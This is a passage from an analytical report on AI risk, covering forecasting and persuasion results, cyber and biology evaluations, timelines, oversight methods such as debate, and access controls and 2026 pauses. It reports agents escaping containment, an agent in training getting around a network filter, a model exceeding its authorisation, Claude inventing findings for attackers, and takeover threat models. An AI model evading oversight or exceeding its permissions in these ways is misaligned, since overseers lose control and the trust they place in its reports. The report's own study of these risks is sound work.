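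The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

As of October 2025, *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, a test where lower scores are better, while GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the best AI systems were likely about level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI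 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI forecasting companies warns that such wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. He adds that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

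These systems may be worse at the forecasts a planner needs most, which are about what will happen if the planner acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. About a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the experts Alexander consulted thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. An AI that equals human forecasters on ordinary questions may therefore not equal them in strategy.

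In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander also tried to estimate how much better than people AI could become at forecasting. He used a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Comparisons with earlier improvements in forecasting and chess gave him possible maximum scores of 56, 65 and 85 for AI. He calculated that if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, systems with these scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He acknowledges that the arithmetic is very rough, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

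If these estimates are right, Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that the margin on a single question will be small. But a small margin can matter a great deal when someone uses it many times. A gambler who wins 54% of even-money bets and stakes 8% of his money each time will typically have about 25 times his starting money after 1,000 independent bets. In a real market, his gains would level off sooner because large bets move prices. Some contests for power, such as a battle or a coup, happen only once, so a few percentage points would often not change the outcome.

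### The margin in persuasion

The most thorough test of the other prediction is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 6,923 people online, who held nearly 19,000 text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In most of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

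The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in each expert group could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
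| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

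The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when claims were false.

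In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence.

These results do not fully refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because giving a few pence to a respected charity barely goes against a person's interests. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the experiment did not compare AI with people who use AI. Still, a threefold difference in donations is substantial. In *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but counts their claims about forecasting and persuasion among the weak points of their essay.

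The follow-up survey is more favourable to the sceptics. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and getting someone to pay attention for 14 minutes may be harder than changing their mind once they do.

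Even a temporary effect matters more when AI can produce it quickly in many people. One person would need more than a hundred working years to hold a 14-minute conversation with each of a million people. Copies of a model could do this in a day and repeat it before an election, but somebody would first have to get access to a million people willing to talk.

### What thinking cannot replace

Kelly makes a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by itself. He argues that nobody could cure cancer or extend life just by thinking about what scientists already know, because researchers need slow experiments on living cells and bodies. A machine developing an entirely new weapon would face similar delays, and would also need a laboratory, materials and people willing to help.

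The best reply is that many harmful acts require no new science. Existing software contains flaws that criminals can exploit, and existing weapons can kill millions of people. Experiments on software are also fast, because a program can test an idea within seconds. The speed of experiments on persuasion depends on the effect being measured. A company could find out in a day which of thousands of messages has the largest immediate effect, but it would have to wait ten months to find out which ones still have an effect by then.

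Kelly's point is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine invents unstoppable technology overnight. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that machines could attack computer networks, where they can practise at their own speed.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network to measure how far AI agents could get in a 32-step attack. In results published in March 2026, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same amount of computing. Giving the agents ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59%. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

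The averages understate how much the last step matters, because an attacker who completes every step but the last still fails to reach the goal. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell from these results whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

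Access to a network also does not guarantee serious harm. In 2017 a program called WannaCry, which did not use AI, spread through computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Researchers later examined hospital records and found no measurable rise in deaths, though deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients. To reach the threshold for serious harm, an attack would probably have to disable essential services for much longer or in many places at once. AI might make this easier by letting a small group attack many targets at the same time.

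### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is a better test of whether knowledge gives people power, because they have to carry out the instructions by hand. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants used harmless materials to attempt a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and leading language models, and the other only the internet.

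Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they failed.

Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main outcome. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025 and are now far behind the best, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current system. It is even weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill that novices lack.

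The result fits the older history of biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and some trained scientists, which is more than most criminals will ever have. It still failed at the practical work when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, and it infected nobody. Biology test scores are therefore a poor measure of danger unless someone also checks what people manage to do with the answers.

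### Misuse of present systems

Even if AI could never become much more intelligent than people, that alone would not make it safe, because people have started wars and killed millions with ordinary human intelligence.

AI systems are already useful to attackers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude in cyberattacks on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but said that it often exaggerated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them. This account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

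The same models can help defenders find flaws before criminals do, as the thousand flaws in Linux suggest. This helps a large company that can correct its software within days. It helps less with the software that runs old hospital equipment or a small town's water supply, which may go years without an update. Attackers have an even greater advantage in biology, because a vaccine takes months to test and distribute even after someone has designed it.

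No misuse of AI has yet caused harm on the scale of a major disaster, so the argument that it could is partly a forecast of what people who already want to do harm will manage to do with AI.

### Large numbers of human-level systems

A system only as capable as a competent person becomes much more powerful when its owner can run a million copies. The clearest examples involve work that governments have struggled to get people to do. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people. A person of ordinary intelligence can listen to a telephone call and write a report on it. Human-level systems could do this for every call in a country, around the clock.

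Rulers have also depended on people who might refuse their orders. In August 1991 the organisers of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader would not have this problem if his officials and soldiers were machines that obeyed him.

There are good objections. The copies need huge data centers, which are easy to find and owned by a handful of companies, so someone could switch them off. An enemy who discovers a weakness in one copy can use it against all of them. Replacing soldiers in a city would also require much better robots than anyone now sells. But these objections apply much less to government surveillance than to a machine uprising, because a government controls the electricity supply and doesn't need robots to watch its citizens.

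### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that requires neither a criminal nor a rebellious machine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate.
2. AI that can do most of this work more cheaply removes the need. A company or country that insists on using people will tend to lose to competitors that do not.
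3. As institutions depend less on people, people lose much of their power to bargain with them.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies with few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws can favour further automation.

People might end up unable to change how their society works, even though no single step looked like a disaster and nobody planned the result. For this to happen, the systems need only be good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs.

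Oil-rich countries give some idea of how this might work. A government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens, and many such governments have been undemocratic. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens used their votes to decide how to manage the money. This suggests that people can keep their influence if strong institutions exist before the change. Pensioners in most democracies also have a lot of political influence without doing paid work, though their states still depend on workers.

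Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), predict instead that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more of people's work will consist of directing AI systems. People would then remain necessary, and the argument's second step would be wrong. The prediction is plausible while AI systems make mistakes that people can recognise, but less so if human supervision slows a company down more than it improves the results, because competitors then have a reason to do without supervision.

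Owners could tell obedient AI systems to protect human influence, but each owner might want this and still put their own company first, just as fishermen who all want to preserve the fish may go on catching too many. Laws can solve such problems, and have done so in some fisheries, but only while the people who want the laws still have enough influence to pass them. Kulveit and colleagues explain how influence could disappear, but they don't provide measurements showing that it has begun to. Their argument also depends on machines replacing most human labour, which current systems are still far from doing.

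## What follows for forecasts, oversight and policy

The largest dangers in the argument would come from machines that do not exist yet, so anyone who wants to prepare has to guess when they might be built and how far they would surpass human abilities.

The right preparations depend on which premises are true. If machines can go far beyond human level and might do harm there, a plan that treats human-level AI as the last stage would soon be out of date, and people would need safeguards that still work on systems they don't fully understand. If machines stall near human level, planning is easier, but it must still address criminals, governments that run millions of copies, and a gradual loss of human influence. Nobody can yet rule out either case, which is a reason to start with measures that help in both and to keep stronger ones available.

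### The brain as a yardstick

For decades, forecasters have used the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because it is the only working example of general intelligence. But if AI need not copy brains, measurements of brains may not be a good guide to its timing. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers were that fast by 2008, but human-level AI had not been developed.

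Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more elaborate version in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of her report, the method has four steps:

1. Choose several biological quantities, or anchors, that might match the computing needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
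2. Turn each anchor into a range of possible totals, and give it a weight according to how plausible it is.
3. Project how much computing the biggest developer could afford in each future year, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

| Anchor | What the training would resemble | Median operations | Weight |
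|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
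| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first nerve cells | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The *horizon* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. Someone learning to catch a ball finds out within a second whether a new technique works, but someone learning to run a company may need years.

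The lifetime anchor shows how much judgment goes into these numbers. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' devices are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because a much lower figure would have implied that some existing systems already had enough training to be transformative, which they plainly were not.

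She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computing every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's economy. The resulting probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an invented dialogue, argues that the biological totals are irrelevant because machines use computation so differently from brains, and researchers search for designs so differently from evolution. It compares relying on these totals to using the brain's 20 watts to forecast how much power the first intelligent computer will use. In Yudkowsky's view, when AGI arrives depends on the computing available, on what people know about building minds, and on how much computing they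 need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He expected researchers to find a method that needs less computing long before 2050, and suspected that enlarging the language models of the time would stop working not far beyond GPT-3.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the method was meant to give a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, not to pinpoint a date. If brute-force training would work at some price, transformative AI should exist by the time somebody can afford it, and a better method would only make it come sooner. This is a good reply as long as brute-force training works at all, which Yudkowsky doubted.

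So far the evidence favours Karnofsky on that point. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of the forecast, AI has improved mainly through more computing and steadily better algorithms, and nothing like the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But Yudkowsky was right that knowledge was the weak part of the calculation. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computing (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

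If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computing of GPT-3, roughly Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, getting there from 2020 would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model, the resulting date was about 2030. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

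The anchors remain untested, because nobody has yet trained a system that meets her definition. But growth is so fast that a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only about three years. A forecaster can therefore use the brain as a rough upper limit without believing that machines will work as it does. The brain does not set a lower limit, since a better design might need far less computing than evolution's.

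### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now mostly start from what AI systems can do. Some extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete, and others extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Suppose that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, a gain of 100% over their unaided speed, and that this gain doubles every five months. They would be 20 times as fast in about 21 months. Neither method requires estimating how much computing the brain does, but forecasters still have to guess which task length or speed-up would mean that machines could do the work alone.

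In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November he and his colleagues published forecasts with much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also cite a guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They admit that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

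Other forecasts define AGI differently or not at all. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters used a demanding definition, a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought this was five to ten years away. According to Inc. Russia, his co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate late that year after a series of scientific results.

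| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | Late 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI above the top tenth of professionals | Median 2050, if it arrives this century |

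Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. A system could take over AI research years before it could outperform the best people in nearly every office job. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously.

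Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. In August, Cotra, who now works at METR, scored her own forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, and progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast. But she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which suits AI, and no AI agent had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

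Researchers disagree about whether present methods are enough to reach human-level AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% of them thought human-level AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. Just over half said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With a sample this small, these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, and people who answer an online survey may not be typical of AI researchers.

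Genewein and colleagues warn that a median date may be of little use for making decisions, because exponential growth turns small uncertainties into enormous ones. If computing and algorithms keep improving at their present pace until the end of the decade, effective computing will grow about a thousandfold. But the researchers also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by then. A government with one plan for 2028 and another for 2050 would be better prepared than one that planned only for the average of the two.

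### Multiplying the premises

Dates of arrival leave out the probability of harm. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing Cotra also used, tried to supply it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from people, with catastrophic results. He had in mind systems that are good at important tasks, can make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He divided the question into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

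| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers become able to build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost control | 40% |
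| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith revised his total to more than 10%. Fairly small increases in several probabilities are enough to double the total, such as raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. Reviewers who used the same six steps differed by much more than a factor of two. Thorstad's total was about two in ten million, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, put it above 77%.

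Some critics think that splitting a forecast into stages makes the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his example, a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. People find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 98%.

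Treating linked steps as independent can cause a large error in a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to make safe. Each of four steps towards disaster has a probability of 0.9 if they are hard to make safe, and 0.1 if they are easy. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each one a probability of 0.5 and multiply them to get about 6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, about 33%.

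Links between steps can also make disaster less likely. An AI system that did a trillion dollars of damage would alarm every government, which might make permanent loss of control less likely. Carlsmith's method allows for such links because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but he or anyone else using it could still misjudge them.

The way a question is split up can inflate the total estimate. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 40%. It is therefore sensible to estimate the total directly as well. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that at least one is wrong. Carlsmith's number covers only loss of control, so the risk from misuse is additional.

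### Checking work that people could not do

Some safety plans reserve the most careful tests for systems that approach human level, but nothing in training marks that point. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players within days, with no change in its training procedure. A developer that wanted to stop at human level would have to test constantly and choose to halt training, while its competitors might carry on. Genewein and colleagues think society may face a series of large changes as AI improves, with the arrival of human-level AI as only one of them.

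AI abilities are so uneven that an overseer who waited for a system to match people at everything would start checking too late. It makes more sense to test for each dangerous ability separately and to decide in advance which result should stop the work.

The people checking an AI system may eventually be less capable than the system itself. In mathematics this need not matter much, because proof checkers such as Lean can verify proofs. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, and Inc. Russia reports that all the main ones succeeded. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

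Most work has no such checker. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one substitute in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which has argued better. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole problem, because the debaters narrow the dispute until it depends on a point the judge can check.

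Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. This is encouraging, but the debaters' only advantage over the judges was information. A debater that also reasons much better than the judges may mislead them in ways its opponent can't explain to them. In the persuasion experiments, people mostly failed to notice when an AI's claims were false.

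Another approach is to train a strong system on a weaker supervisor's judgments and see whether it outperforms the supervisor. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but worse than it could when trained on correct answers. An overseer who relied on this method would be trusting the strong system to infer what the supervisor meant, even where the supervisor was wrong.

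Overseers can also measure how well their checks work. If a company plants 20 known errors in an AI system's work and its reviewers find 18, they catch about 90% of errors like those. The estimate doesn't cover errors the company would not have thought of, which are the ones a superhuman system is most likely to make. For work with serious consequences, it may be safer to release results slowly and undo them if they go wrong than to rely on understanding them fully beforehand. This doesn't work for decisions that can't be undone, such as releasing a virus.

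### Limits on capability and pace

The most direct response to a possible superintelligence is to forbid it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton was among the first to sign.

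Such a ban would be valuable if machines can go far beyond people and nobody knows how to control them. If machines can't go that far, the ban would prohibit something impossible, but enforcing it could still delay useful work. Nobody can measure a system's intelligence before training it, so a regulator would have to limit something measurable, such as the computing used in training. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit will allow about 240 times as much effective computing after five years as it did at first. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, or test the finished systems as well.

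Other proposals would slow development without forbidding any particular result. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed only to the first step, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, but they can't slow it down unless somebody gives them the authority. Ord lists more forceful options, including monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels.

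Slowing down gives researchers and governments more time to respond, and they can lift the restrictions if AI levels off near human ability. Developers may need to build the means of slowing down early, though, because a rule that takes two years to negotiate would come too late for a system that might arrive in one. In August, Cotra still considered an intelligence explosion in 2026 possible, and she welcomed efforts to create the option of deliberate pacing, whether or not anyone uses it.

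### Limits on access and knowledge

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that governments should focus on what AI systems can do and know. He defines control as the actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. A fairly stupid system in charge of a power grid could do great damage, while even a perfect mind has almost no effect on the world without control.

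He writes that a superintelligence can cause a sudden catastrophe only if it already has the necessary knowledge or acquires it quickly, converts it quickly into control over something dangerous, and then misuses that control. Governments and companies can interrupt this sequence by keeping dangerous knowledge secret and by requiring independent approval for important actions, so that a machine that has persuaded one employee still needs a second signature or a physical key.

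Luuk tests the idea with a simple simulation in which agents look for ideas that work. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are good, the chance that its next choice is a good one is

β + (1 − β) × r

When half of all ideas are good, a highly intelligent agent (β = 0.9) finds good ones only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary agent (β = 0.1). When one in a hundred is good, it finds them 8.3 times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare good ideas are. Compulsory approvals reduce this lead further. In the simulated digital world, they cut it from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission.

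The limit of nine, however, comes from the model's assumptions. Both agents choose from the same list, and the ordinary one already picks the best idea a tenth of the time. A system that thought of ideas missing from the list, or could tell without testing that most ideas would fail, might have a much larger lead. Luuk accepts that the model leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone. The result about approvals is more robust, since it depends only on clever agents having to wait too.

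He also argues against limiting intelligence itself. If self-improvement is fast, nobody will be able to reduce a system's intelligence in time, so containment has to be in place beforehand. If it is slow, limits on access and knowledge will work as well. He overlooks that intelligence can also be limited beforehand, by not training the system. But he is right that this would do nothing about systems that already have dangerous knowledge or too much access.

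Luuk concedes that his safeguards are weakest where everything is digital, because an agent may act before anyone can respond. The attack on Hugging Face showed how this can happen, when agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. He recommends putting physical steps back into important digital systems, such as keys that a person must turn. Companies have a reason to remove such steps, because customers pay for agents that work without waiting.

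### Resilience without limits on capability

Narayanan and Kapoor would make society better at withstanding harm rather than limit what AI can do. They recommend that governments collect evidence about how people use AI, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences close to the likely targets. For example, a bank that checks unusual payments can stop a fraud no matter which model wrote the scam message. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because such restrictions concentrate power and leave everyone depending on a few companies whose safeguards might fail.

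Resilience suits the slow spread of AI that its proponents predict, which would give hospitals and water companies time to improve their systems. If AI advances as quickly as Lifland and colleagues expect, many of these organisations won't finish in time, and some harms can't be defended against well at the target. But resilience is still the easiest of these policies to justify to someone unsure about the whole argument, because a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better off whether the cause is a superintelligence, a criminal or a power cut.

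The policies can also work together. Slower development gives defenders more time, and limits on access reduce the damage if a system is more capable than its developer thought. The main conflict is over open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor value them because they spread power and help defenders, but limits on access can't work once a dangerous model is on thousands of private computers.

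### The pauses of 2026 and the costs of delay

Companies paused some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended outside cyber tests and, for several weeks, some riskier training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

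A week later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable product for safety, but weaker evidence that voluntary restraint will be enough, because OpenAI itself decided when to stop and can decide when to start again. A model that the public can't use may still be running inside the company, where the September incident happened.

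Going further faces strong opposition. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis has said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and had recently warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, and almost half expected AI's long-term effects to be good.

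Delaying advanced AI has drawbacks, since AI might speed up medical research and make many goods cheaper. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. On these assumptions, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses if it reduced that chance by as little as a hundredth of a percentage point.

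The calculation depends on the assumption that delay reduces the risk. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a year's delay, it would lead to the same number of deaths with no benefit. If only the more careful companies paused, a less careful one might take the lead, and the delay could increase the risk. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals. A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove this problem, but governments would need a way to check that foreign companies were obeying it.
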